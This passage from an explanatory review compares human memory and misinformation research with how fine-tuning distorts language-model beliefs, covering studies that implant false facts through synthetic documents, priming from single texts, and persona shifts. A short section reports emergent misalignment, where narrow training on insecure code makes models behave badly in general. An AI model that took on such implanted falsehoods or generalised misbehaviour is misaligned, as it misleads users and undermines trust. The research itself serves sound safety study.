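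Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated one of these experiments online with 78 people. Participants read no correction, a plain correction, or a correction followed by evidence of arson. Both kinds of correction clearly reduced references to the paint and cylinders. In Johnson and Seifert's original results, the difference between the three groups had an effect size of $f = 0.39$, which is close to what is conventionally called large. This figure doesn't measure how much the false claim still influenced people after the correction. Measuring that requires a group that never read the claim, and studies with such a group usually find that corrected readers still mention the claim more often.

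*Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022) describes two main explanations. The first is that readers build a mental model of what caused the fire. Removing the cylinders from that model leaves a gap, and many people prefer a complete but wrong account to an incomplete one. The second is that both the claim and its correction stay in memory, and the claim sometimes comes to mind without the correction.

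The first explanation implies that a correction works better if it offers another cause, such as arson. Buczel and colleagues report that the most effective method combines an alternative explanation with a warning, and that repeating a correction helps when the misinformation was itself repeated. None of these methods completely removes the misinformation's influence. Offering an alternative sometimes doesn't help at all, and in Connor Desai and Reimers's first experiment the data slightly favoured no difference between a correction that offered arson as the cause and a plain correction.

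The human findings suggest that after a model is fine-tuned on a falsehood, training it on the truth might make it answer direct questions correctly again, while it still draws conclusions from the falsehood. Corrections that explain what actually happened should work better than bare denials.

### Fifty-two facts

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested how training on repeated false statements affects a model. They paired each of 52 facts with a plausible false alternative, such as that hockey players hit a "ball" rather than a puck. They then trained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on text that contained only these false claims, written in styles from forum posts to academic prose. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer afterwards.

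| Share of training statements that were false | False answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

According to the paper's abstract, mixtures of 50% or more flipped more than 55% of answers, but in the detailed results only mixtures of 90% or more did. The share of unclear answers changed little, so the models mostly replaced one answer with another.

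Concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones, which is some evidence against the idea that frequent exposure before fine-tuning protects a belief. Common facts may have shifted more because the competing answers are also common words, such as "ball", which training can easily make more probable.

To locate the change inside the network, Churina and colleagues measured which of the two answers the activations favoured at each layer. When at least half of the statements were false, the preference for the false answer appeared mainly in the last dozen of the 3-billion-weight model's 36 layers. The layer varied by fact, and one fact had already flipped at the ninth. The researchers then copied activations from an undamaged model into the damaged one at the last position of the question. This restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases, but worked less well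 where the false preference was strong.

This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it may seem, because the copied activations came from a model that could still produce the correct answer, so they could have supplied it. Palit and colleagues' edit removed only part of what fine-tuning had added, so any knowledge that returned must have been in the model's own weights.

The false beliefs transferred unevenly between languages. Correct answers became rarer in both English and Russian, but in English the models moved towards the false answer, while in Russian more of their answers became unclear. A test in Russian that counted only the implanted falsehood would therefore miss much of the drop in accuracy.

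The models also gave justifications for the false answers. After up to 300 training steps, these were coherent but wrong, for instance that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, the models still gave the false answers, but the justifications broke down into loops and fragments. By then the training had damaged more than 52 beliefs, which makes the later results harder to interpret.

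### A sudden flip or a steady slide

Churina and colleagues found that the model's beliefs often flipped abruptly after its preference had seemed stable for a long time. They suggest that a false association stays latent until exposure reaches a critical threshold, but a steady process can produce the same pattern.

Take a question with only two possible answers. Each time the model trains on the false one, the true answer's margin $m$ falls by an amount that depends on how improbable the false answer still is:

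$$\Delta m = -c\,(1 - p_{\text{false}}) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{false}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Suppose the margin starts at 10 and $c$ is 0.1. At first the margin falls by almost 0.1 per repetition. The false answer's probability is only 0.7% after 50 repetitions, but it reaches 11% after 80, 50% after 110 and 79% after 150. Anyone who looked only at the model's answers would see little change for a long time and then a sudden switch, although the margin had been falling all along.

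This curve also differs from the human one. In people the first repetition has the largest effect, whereas early repetitions hardly change the model's answer if its belief is firm. The causes differ too. People mistake the feeling of fluency for evidence, while training raises the probability of a sentence directly, because doing so lowers the loss.

Ye and colleagues report that explicitly marking a claim as false eliminated the illusory truth effect. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, began some of their training documents with a statement that the text was synthetic and meant to instil a false belief. This label weakened the effect of training, but the documents still increased the model's belief in the claim. They prevented the belief only when they also trained the model to pretend that the claim was true.

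When the training text contradicts itself, the loss is lowest if the model gives each answer the probability with which it appears. The margin then settles at:

$$m^{*} = \ln \frac{n_{\text{true}}}{n_{\text{false}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{true}}$ and $n_{\text{false}}$ are the numbers of true and false statements. With 10% false statements the margin is 2.2, with 50% it is zero, and with 90% it is −2.2. The preferred answer changes at 50%, but the margin changes smoothly through that point.

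Data from *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) fit this surprisingly well. Tian and Rizoiu trained small Qwen models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France. In one condition, each country had 500 false statements and 465 true ones, so the formula gives a margin of −0.07. The smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. The margin, measured as the average difference in log-probability per token, had dropped from 18.4 to 0.15 in those cases and from 16.4 to −0.30 in the 18 that flipped. Both groups had moved about equally far, so a test that counts right answers would have passed 15 beliefs whose margins had fallen almost to zero.

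This supports a graded effect, although it compares endpoints rather than following each margin during training. Measuring each fact's margin at closely spaced points in training would settle the question. If the effect is graded, the margin falls steadily before the flip, and facts with a larger initial margin flip later. If there is a threshold, the margin stays level and then drops, even with smaller training steps.

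As another test, the researchers could slowly raise the share of false statements until the belief flips, then lower it again. If the process is graded, the old belief should return at about the same mixture, provided that training runs long enough at each stage. If the new belief locks in past a threshold, restoring the old one would take a much larger share of true statements.

### Training on the truth

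Few researchers have implanted a false belief in a model and then trained it on the truth. Tian and Rizoiu's study is the most direct test so far, and it measured decisions as well as answers. The model plays a game in which it answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is among four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city, out of eight, that best fits the answers. The rule still works if one answer is wrong, and a random pick is right 12.5% of the time.

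Even before any correction, the falsehoods affected the models' answers more than their decisions. Eight models trained on false capitals preferred them in 96 to 100% of direct comparisons, but picked them in the game only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on the truth. If a belief must hold across different questions, these models only partly believed the falsehoods.

The researchers then trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on the true capitals, after earlier training in which false statements had either replaced the true ones or appeared alongside them.

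| | False statements replaced true ones | False statements appeared alongside true ones |
|---|---|---|
| True capital preferred after correction | 96–100% | 99% |
| Game accuracy before correction | 81–94% | 89% |
| Game accuracy after correction | 11% | 83% |
| Games in which the corrected model picked the false capital | 25 of 825 | 31 of 825 |

The models at 11% had largely lost the ability to answer the yes-or-no questions, saying yes about half the time whatever the right answer was. They also rarely picked the false capital, which random picks would have landed on about 103 times in 825 games. This differs from continued influence in people, who give answers shaped by the false claim after reading about the warehouse. The correction seems to have done the damage in a way that depended on the earlier false training, since the same correction left models that had never seen the falsehoods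 at 88%.

The other condition is closer to the human effect, because some trace of the falsehood remained after the correction. The models trained on the falsehood and then corrected gave the right answer, but typically by a margin of about 5, compared with 13 to 17 in models that had received the same correction without the false training. When told to use the false capital in the game, they did so in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for the models without the false training.

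These results come from three runs of one small model. Tian and Rizoiu also tried correcting versions of Llama and Gemma, but even the models that hadn't been trained on falsehoods lost much of their ability to make the decisions, so the falsehoods can't explain the loss.

False beliefs did not fade on their own. After 2,048 further updates on text that did not mention the affected countries, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Corrected beliefs were more stable. After correction, one Llama and one Gemma model were trained further on unrelated text, and neither repeated the falsehood in 48 test questions. This is only weak evidence against relapse, because each model had one run.

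Restoring the direct answers took fairly little training. In the study that kept the true statements, the model preferred the true capital in all 165 comparisons at the first check, a quarter of the way through the correction. In another test, a Gemma model answered all 48 factual questions correctly after seeing each true fact 32 times. The researchers didn't look for the minimum amount of training, so less might have been enough. Neither figure measures how much training it would take to restore decisions.

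There is even less evidence about reasoning. Tian and Rizoiu asked uncorrected models about the currency or continent of a country's capital. The models with 1.5 billion weights gave the false city's currency or continent in 63 of 231 answers when they had to name the capital first, but in only one when they had to answer directly. No published study appears to have run this test after a correction, when any remaining effect of the falsehood would be hardest to notice.

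Another way to correct a belief is to remove the change that caused it. Model editing writes a fact into a network by directly altering selected weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that dropping the strongest components of the edited weights can bring back answers close to the originals. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) finds that writing the old fact back with another edit is more likely to damage other edited facts than this kind of reversal is. Both results concern edits rather than ordinary fine-tuning, but like the game, they suggest that training over a falsehood can itself do harm.

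### The number and the story

No study of language models appears to have compared plain corrections with ones that supply an alternative explanation. Tian and Rizoiu's work on real misinformation suggests what such a correction would have to address. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

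After training on the posts, a small Qwen model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires. It did so in 3 of 36 answers after training on corrected versions, and in 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, and others gave 13 or 133. The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that mentioned arrests for arson led to arrest claims in 58% of answers when the number was the correct 24, and in 67% when it was 183. Passages that mentioned alleged charges instead led to no arrest claims with either number.

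A correction that replaced 183 with 24 would therefore have left most of the false account in place. In the warehouse fire, too, it was the supposed cause that persisted. But the comparison with continued influence is only partial, because the bushfire models had not learned the false account and then been retrained on the truth. When the researchers put the correct legal categories in the prompt, the arrest claims disappeared from all 12 answers, although three still gave a wrong number of charges.

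## One surprising sentence: effects on unrelated beliefs

In the bushfire experiments, many posts told the same false story, but a single short text can also change what a model says about things the text never mentions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained a model on a fanciful passage about hurricanes that ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model began to describe human skin, sand and polluted water as vermilion.

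The colour of sand is a bystander belief here. The researchers call the effect priming, a psychology term for how one experience influences a person's response to the next.

### Twelve words in 1,320 texts

The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, write 1,320 short texts, each with one of 12 keywords near its end. The keywords were colours, places, jobs and foods, such as "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "electrician" and "haggis". Each keyword appeared in 110 texts of 11 kinds, from true facts and dull stories to false encyclopedia entries and jumbled words.

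Each text had its own training run. While a model was learning to follow instructions, the text took the place of one of the eight examples in 20 consecutive updates. In other runs, the model was training on Wikipedia and saw the text in 40 updates. The researchers then gave the model openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and compared the keyword's probability before and after:

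$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over openings } j \text{ of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid j)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid j)}$$

Suppose the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.01% to 2% for sand and from 0.02% to 1% for polluted water. The ratios are 200 and 50, so the priming score is their average, 125. The model would still almost always name another colour, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a belief has changed. In some cases, though, the keyword did replace answers the model had been confident in.

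### How improbable the word was

Sun and colleagues compared eight possible predictors of the score that could be measured before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's loss on the whole text. The best predictor was the probability the model gave to the keyword in that text before training. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little when it was higher. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. The relationship was already clear after training on the text three times, with presentations spaced 20 updates apart.

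A rare word has more room to become probable than a common one, but this doesn't fully explain the relationship, which also appears among the 110 texts that share a keyword. Those texts have the same test openings and starting probabilities, so the context in which the word appeared during training must matter.

Part of the explanation is that an improbable word causes a larger update overall, mainly because training has to keep raising its score for longer. The first update raises the score in proportion to $1-p$, so it is almost the same for a word with a probability of one in a thousand (0.999) as for one in a hundred thousand (0.99999). But to bring a word to 50%, training has to raise its log-odds by 2.2 if it starts at 10%, by 6.9 from one in a thousand, and by 11.5 from one in a hundred thousand.

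If each update also affects the model's answers to similar questions, priming should grow as the model learns the text. It did in PaLM 2 over the first five updates, but not in Llama or Gemma. This account doesn't explain the threshold either, and Sun and colleagues say they still don't understand the mechanism.

Similarity clearly plays a part. After learning about vermilion, a model was much less likely to produce the word when asked about countries or jobs than when asked about colours, although some effect remained. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that new facts similarly caused errors mostly about the same type of fact, with some about other types. In the associative-memory account, questions about colour have overlapping keys. Repeating a text also pushes the model towards the same answer each time, so the effects add up, as they did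 when all the answers about new people came from one half of the possible answers.

Research on human interference would have given someone a reason to test questions about colour, but not to expect one text about vermilion to do far more harm than another. Osgood's surface predicts interference from the similarity of cues and responses, without accounting for how surprising their pairing is.

### Two remedies

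To test whether improbability causes priming, the researchers made the keyword more probable while keeping the claim. For example, they rewrote a text that said a ripe banana is vermilion so that it called the banana a bright red-orange before calling it vermilion. Their other remedy was to undo the largest 8% of the weight changes after training and keep the rest. The table shows the median reduction in the priming score.

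| Remedy | PaLM 2 | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading up to the keyword | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Undoing the largest weight changes | 96% | about 70% | about 50% |

The models still learned the original texts in both cases. The researchers tried the rewriting on the four texts per keyword that had caused the most priming, and extreme cases tend to look milder when measured again. But ordinary rewording reduced priming less, so this tendency can't fully explain the drop. A more serious problem is that the score tracks only the keyword, so it wouldn't change if the rewritten text led the model to call sand red-orange.

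Sun and colleagues found the second remedy by accident and can't explain why it works. When they kept only the largest 15% of the changes, the model retained both the text and the priming. The largest changes therefore seem to be enough to produce both, but only the priming seems to depend heavily on them.

### Human priming and surprise

In 1971, David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt found that people recognise pairs of related words, such as "bread" and "butter", faster than unrelated pairs. This effect, a kind of priming, usually fades within seconds. Other kinds last longer. In 1982, Endel Tulving and colleagues reported that people were still better at completing fragments of words they had studied a week earlier. But priming mainly makes a word easier to recognise or produce, and someone who has just read "vermilion" doesn't conclude from it that sand is vermilion.

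Putting a text in a model's prompt is closer to human priming than training the model on it. When Sun and colleagues put their texts in the prompt, the relationship between improbability and priming was much weaker. The effect they call priming comes mostly from training, so it may last much longer than priming in humans.

An earlier paper, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), measured how long models remember such texts. One of its five absurd claims was that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago. After training on this claim, a PaLM model also gave 79 as the speed at which mammals run and the distance they travel. Even when the model had seen a claim only ten times, it could still predict some of the claim's keywords after 10,000 more steps of training on other material. It forgot sensible sentences with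 the same keywords, as well as jumbled versions, much faster.

The researchers compare this to how people remember moderately novel events better than boring or incomprehensible ones. The comparison is tentative because it rests on only five claims. The jumbled versions also caused less priming than the absurd claims, which does not fit neatly with the 2025 result, since the keywords in a jumbled sentence are presumably improbable too. Improbability may matter only when the surrounding sentence makes some sense.

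In the 2025 paper, Sun and colleagues also draw a parallel with the hippocampus, where surprise triggers the storage of new memories. This fits the finding that absurd claims last, but it doesn't explain why they affect unrelated beliefs, because research on surprise mostly concerns memory for the surprising event itself. In the theory of complementary learning systems, fast storage in the hippocampus even protects general knowledge. A model trained repeatedly on one odd text is more like the network that was trained on the penguin alone and then got robins wrong.

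### Three false facts in Llama 3

The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* examines a wider range of other beliefs. Its author trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights on synthetic documents about one of three falsehoods: wrong instructions for baking cakes, a dwarf planet discovered in 2024, and mathematical results that depend on where you are. A probe then estimated how true each model took statements to be. The table shows the average change in these estimates, which range from 0 to 1. Each set of related beliefs or negations contained 20 statements.

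| False fact | Model | Target belief | Related beliefs | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cakes | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Mathematics | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The related beliefs should rise if the model draws conclusions from the falsehood. For example, a new dwarf planet makes it more likely that schools have updated their science curricula. These beliefs rose in all three cases in the smaller model, but clearly in only one in the larger model. The dwarf planet is a poor test because the claim's probe scores were already 0.94 and 0.85 before training.

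The smaller model also changed its ratings of unrelated statements, such as one about how long sloths can hold their breath, while the larger model's ratings of these were more stable. Classic interference experiments could not have shown the difference between such changes and reasonable inferences from a false premise, because learning that "dax" goes with "regal" implies nothing about the other pairs on the list.

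The post's most striking claim is that training on false facts makes true and false statements harder to tell apart. Before training, the average ratings of plainly true and plainly false statements differed by 0.88 in the larger model.

| Training data for the larger model | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|
| Travel-booking dialogues | 0.88 |
| Helpful-assistant conversations | 0.89 |
| False facts about cakes | 0.78 |
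| False facts about a dwarf planet | 0.73 |
| False facts about mathematics | 0.67 |
| Ordinary mathematics problems | 0.75 |

Training on ordinary mathematics reduced the gap more than training on the false cake recipes did. The effect therefore doesn't require falsehood, and the post's conclusion that false facts specifically cause it doesn't follow. The author didn't match the datasets exactly for length, so the mathematics and the false documents may have changed the weights more than the conversations did.

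The gap also shrank differently in the two models. In the larger model, true statements fell from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83. In the smaller one, they stayed above 0.9 and false statements rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. New probes fitted after training still showed the effect, so an outdated probe can't fully explain it. But a model can shift towards "true" or "false" in general without losing knowledge, as the model that always answered YES showed.

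### Do extreme beliefs move most?

The post also reports that beliefs rated near 0 or 1 moved more than those in the middle. Related beliefs with low initial ratings rose most, and negations with high initial ratings fell most. This appears to contradict the idea that a large margin protects a belief, but two features of the measurement could contribute to the pattern.

One is the limited scale. A statement rated 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, so among beliefs that training pushes upwards, those that start low have the most room to move. The other is regression to the mean. If the ratings are equally spread out before and after training, and correlate by $\rho$, the expected correlation between a statement's first rating and its change is:

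$$\text{correlation} = -\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The formula gives a negative correlation even if extreme beliefs are no less stable than others. With $\rho = 0.7$, it gives −0.39, the average correlation the post reports for negations. The post reports −0.67 for related beliefs. For the formula to give that value, $\rho$ would have to be about 0.1, meaning that ratings before and after training were almost uncorrelated. Regression could therefore explain all of the trend for negations, but probably not all of the trend for related beliefs.

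The unrelated statements showed no such trend, which is evidence against a pure artefact. But their ratings hardly changed in the larger model, and ratings that hardly change can't regress much, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. The post therefore doesn't show that confident beliefs are unusually fragile. Kaplan and colleagues' results with real cities are a better guide to unrelated beliefs, and in those results "highly known" facts survived better.

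### Thirty-eight states

In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported experiments on what they called weird generalization. They fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to behave as if it were in the 19th century, even on questions unrelated to birds. For example, it could answer that the United States has 38 states, which was true between 1876 and 1889.

The wrong answer here has a different source from the earlier ones. "Greece" for Milan and "vermilion" for sand came from the fine-tuning data, but a list of birds doesn't contain the number 38. The model must have learned that in pretraining, along with much else about the period. Interference might make the model forget how many states there are now, but it wouldn't explain why its errors fit the same date.

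*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains the result as an inference about who is speaking. A model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of writers and characters. On this account, training it to give a particular answer makes it behave more like a character who would give that answer. Someone who uses archaic bird names is more likely to live in the 19th century, and would also say the US has 38 states.

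A rough calculation shows how quickly such evidence could accumulate. Suppose the odds that the speaker is from the 19th century start at 1 to 10,000, and such a speaker is five times as likely as a modern one to use each name. If each name counts as separate evidence, the odds after $n$ names are:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{5^n}{10{,}000}$$

After six names, the odds are about 1.6 to 1. Training could have a similar effect without carrying out this calculation if it strengthens whatever the model already uses to represent a speaker's era.

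Emergent misalignment provides more direct evidence. Narrow training on bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Marks and colleagues point out that this broad change disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is the same, so interference from learning it should be about the same, but the evidence about the speaker changes because the speaker is now only following instructions.

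In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers removed a set of directions associated with personas from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, and broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding those directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced broad misalignment. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects also increased the misalignment, which makes sense if each subject is further evidence about the speaker.

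Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each test prompt was to the centre of the training data in the original model's representations. The fine-tuned model behaved worse on prompts closer to the centre, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prompting a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. They grouped the prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so the relationship is probably weaker for individual prompts. Still, similarity seems to affect how far the change spreads, even if an inference about the speaker determines what the change is. They did not study assumptions about the era.

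Similarity in wording may be the wrong kind to measure. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that, under certain conditions, training on a few examples must change a model's other outputs:

$$\text{average squared change elsewhere} \;\geq\; c\,\gamma^2 \times \text{average squared change on the training examples}$$

Here $c$ depends on the network, and $\gamma$ measures how much the weight changes needed to learn the new examples also affect the other outputs. In tests on small models, this overlap predicted the spillover, but similarity between the inputs did not. The theorem could explain why learning bird names affects answers about politics at all, but it doesn't explain why the new answers would all fit the 1880s.

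How far a narrow lesson spreads also depends on how well the model learns it. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a regular relationship between how often a trained persona appears within the training subject and how often it appears outside it. Changing the learning rate or the length of training reduced the spread mostly by weakening the lesson. Training only the later layers worked better for unsafe behaviour, because the model still learned the lesson but showed it less outside the training subject.

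It is harder to predict from the data what such a change will be. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find thousands of small datasets with unexpected effects. Of those that gave a small Qwen model a 19th-century persona, 85% had a significant effect on all five other models tested. Some effects disappeared when the researchers repeated the training, as Betley and colleagues had also seen. Machine-learning researchers who read samples from 64 datasets named an effect correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model scored 86%, partly because it often chose an effect that most of the datasets had.

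Interference experiments could not have revealed this kind of change, because a list of word pairs has no author whose era matters. A person who reads old bird names may decide that the book is old, but still knows what year it is. Ranking beliefs by fan, strength or similarity to the bird names would have placed the number of US states among the beliefs least likely to change.

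## Where the human findings carry over and where they do not

Human memory research predicts some of the seven cases better than others. In the table, "supported" means that models behaved as the human finding predicts, even if the researchers ran the experiment for another reason.

| Case | Human finding | Prediction for fine-tuned models | Model evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts learned in sequence | Later learning harms earlier memories, and mixing in old material protects them | Fine-tuning harms older facts, but less if the data include some of them | Twenty facts in Qwen3; the biomedical codes | Supported |
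| Similarity | Similar cues with different answers interfere most | Beliefs about subjects that resemble the new ones suffer most | Invented cities | Supported between training sets, untested within one |
| Facts per subject | People confirm a fact more slowly if they have learned many others about its subject | New claims about Napoleon weaken old beliefs about him | Only experiments with the facts in a prompt | Untested |
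| Misled eyewitnesses | Misinformation makes some memories unusable, perhaps without erasing them | Some lost facts are still in the weights | Red and blue answers; the edited OLMo 2 | Supported early in training, mixed later |
| Errors in stories | Knowing the truth gives little protection against plausible errors, but people reject blatant ones | Models adopt plausible falsehoods and reject absurd ones | Twenty-four implanted facts | Supported for plausible falsehoods, mixed for absurd ones |
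| Repetition and correction | The first repetition adds most, and corrected claims still affect reasoning | Early repetitions do most harm, and corrected models still reason from the falsehood | Fifty-two facts; the false capitals | Mixed for repetition, untested for reasoning after correction |
| Surprise | Surprising texts are memorable, with no known effect on unrelated beliefs | Bystander beliefs stay as they were | Vermilion sand; 38 states | Contradicted |

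In the human experiment, the first repetition of a statement had the largest effect, and most of the statements were ones people knew nothing about. The arithmetic of training produces the same pattern in a model that starts out undecided between two answers. A firm belief in a model barely moves at first and then flips, but this is not strong evidence that the human finding fails to carry over, because nobody has compared people and models on beliefs of similar strength.

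"Contradicted" is a little too strong in the last row. Psychologists never showed that one odd sentence leaves other beliefs unchanged, because they had no reason to check.

### Which beliefs are most at risk

The two rankings that follow are inferences from these comparisons. No experiment has tested all these kinds of belief in one training run to see which are distorted first. The confidence column gives a rough judgement of how likely each ranking position is to be right.

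For target beliefs, suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of consistent documents for each falsehood. The last row is the only one where most of the documents state the truth.

| Place | Target belief | Invented example | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weakly held, with a plausible replacement | A village museum opened in 1962, and the documents give 1964 | High |
| 2 | Firmly held, with a plausible replacement | A standard piano has 88 keys, and the documents give 85 | Fairly high |
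| 3 | Firmly held, with a replacement that clashes with much else the model knows | Ice floats on water, and in the documents it sinks | Moderate |
| 4 | Firmly held, and confirmed far more often than contradicted | The Danube flows into the Black Sea, as nine documents in ten state | Low |

The order mainly follows how strongly a model favors the truth over the particular falsehood, the best predictor Slocum and colleagues found. The belief about ice is safer, but it could end up inconsistent, as the belief about gravity did. The last two beliefs could easily swap places, because the evidence for them comes from models of very different sizes. Making the documents look less trustworthy would probably not move any of these beliefs down the list.

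For bystander beliefs, suppose that the developer teaches the model the home towns of 5,000 invented football clubs, all of them in Brazil.

| Place | Bystander belief | Invented example | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weakly held, about a subject that resembles the new ones | The home town of a minor Italian club | High |
| 2 | Firmly held, about a subject that resembles the new ones | Juventus plays in Turin | Fairly high |
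| 3 | Answers a similar question about a different kind of subject | The home city of a Polish orchestra | Moderate |
| 4 | Concerns a known subject about which the data add other claims | The shirt colours of a real club, if the data also contain new claims about its history | Low |
| 5 | Depends on who seems to be speaking, and when | Italy uses the euro, if the entries read like a 1950s almanac | Low |
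| 6 | Rehearsed with old examples during training | The home towns of real clubs that the developer mixes in | High |

Because the invented clubs in this example are all in Brazil, every new fact pushes the model's answers towards Brazilian towns. The model is therefore likely to stop expressing beliefs whose answers are elsewhere. Palit and colleagues found that this kind of collapse is deeper at higher learning rates. In OLMo 2, it also became deeper and lasted longer when they used four times as many invented people. A developer could mostly avoid this collapse by spreading the clubs over the whole world, though the slower damage through similarity would remain.

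The fifth place is little more than a guess, because we don't yet have a good way to tell from the data whether the almanac style will change whom the model imitates.

### Differences in mechanism

A person who learns a list of words also remembers the occasion, at least for a while. A model has no separate store for episodes, and this mostly weakens the predictions about recovery. MacLeod describes a 1948 experiment in which Benton Underwood had people learn two lists with the same cues. Five hours later they recalled the second list better. After two days they recalled both equally well, because they had forgotten some of the second list and none of the first. An idle model does not change in this way. Palit and colleagues cite older studies in which small networks regained forgotten associations while learning unrelated ones, but that required further training.

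Because a model has no separate store, a belief's age is also a poor guide to whether fine-tuning will distort it. *A Theory About Why We Forget What We Once Knew* argues that experiments in which one cue gets two answers may have little to do with everyday forgetting, and that ordinary mental activity can damage recent memories until they have had time to consolidate. If so, a person's old memories are safer partly because they are old. A model's weights don't consolidate between training runs, so a fact learned early in pretraining has no such advantage unless later text repeated it.

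Ordinary training also leaves no reliable record of where a claim came from. This weakens predictions about warnings and discredited sources. Telling people that a claim is false or its source is discredited works, if it helps at all, by helping them set the claim aside. Models can learn to treat tagged text differently, but only if the tag is in the text during training, and even then it doesn't reliably keep the claim out of the model's other answers.

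Human interference experiments usually find harm when the old and new material have something in common. In a network, each update can change every weight the developer hasn't frozen, so the human findings don't justify assuming that beliefs unrelated to the training material will survive. Similarity still helps predict where the damage concentrates, but the similarity that matters is in the network's representations, which may not match a person's sense of what is related.

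An engineer chooses the order of training, whereas a witness can't arrange to hear the rumour before seeing the accident. If the engineer shuffles old and new facts together, neither comes first, and the distinction between retroactive and proactive interference no longer applies. The engineer can also restart from a saved copy of the model. These choices weaken any prediction about the amount of forgetting. Barnes and Underwood's participants kept more than half of the old answers under one schedule, and there is no reason to expect that figure from a training run.

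Finally, people can decline to believe what they read, as they usually do with a claim like the one about Pluto. Standard fine-tuning raises the probability of the training text whether or not the model would have called it true. This weakens the prediction about absurd falsehoods, though perhaps less so for reinforcement learning, where the model trains on answers it produced itself.

### Does reinforcement learning do the same damage?

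Nearly all the experiments so far used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce text that someone else supplies. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they tried many training settings with both methods so they could compare models that had learned the task equally well.

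The models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost much more. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in other abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for something that would predict forgetting under either method. The best predictor was how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original answers:

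$$D = \text{average over questions } x \text{ of } \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the same probability after training. This is a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A developer can calculate it using only the new task, without a list of everything the model had already learned.

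They tested the idea in a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd. It could name any even digit for an even image, so many different sets of answers were fully correct. The distance $D$ explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about a separate task, recognising clothes. The size of the weight changes explained only 34 to 58%, depending on how they measured it, and changes in the internal activations explained 52 to 55%. In the language models, where both forgetting and distance are harder to measure, $D$ explained 71%.

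An example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original network. Suppose the image is a 4, and the network gives 50% to "4", 19% to "6", 1% to "0" and 30% to odd digits. If training rewards only even answers, the smallest change that makes the network always right is to remove the odd digits and scale up the rest, to 71%, 27% and 1%. Supervised fine-tuning on the label "0" is just as correct by the rules of the task, but it moves nearly all the probability to an answer that had 1%. Measured with the two sets of probabilities swapped, the distance is $\ln(1/0.7) = 0.36$ for the smallest change and $\ln(1/0.01) = 4.6$ for fine-tuning on "0".

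Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest fully correct solution. Their proof measures closeness by the swapped distance, which predicted forgetting slightly less well (93%) than $D$ in the digit experiment.

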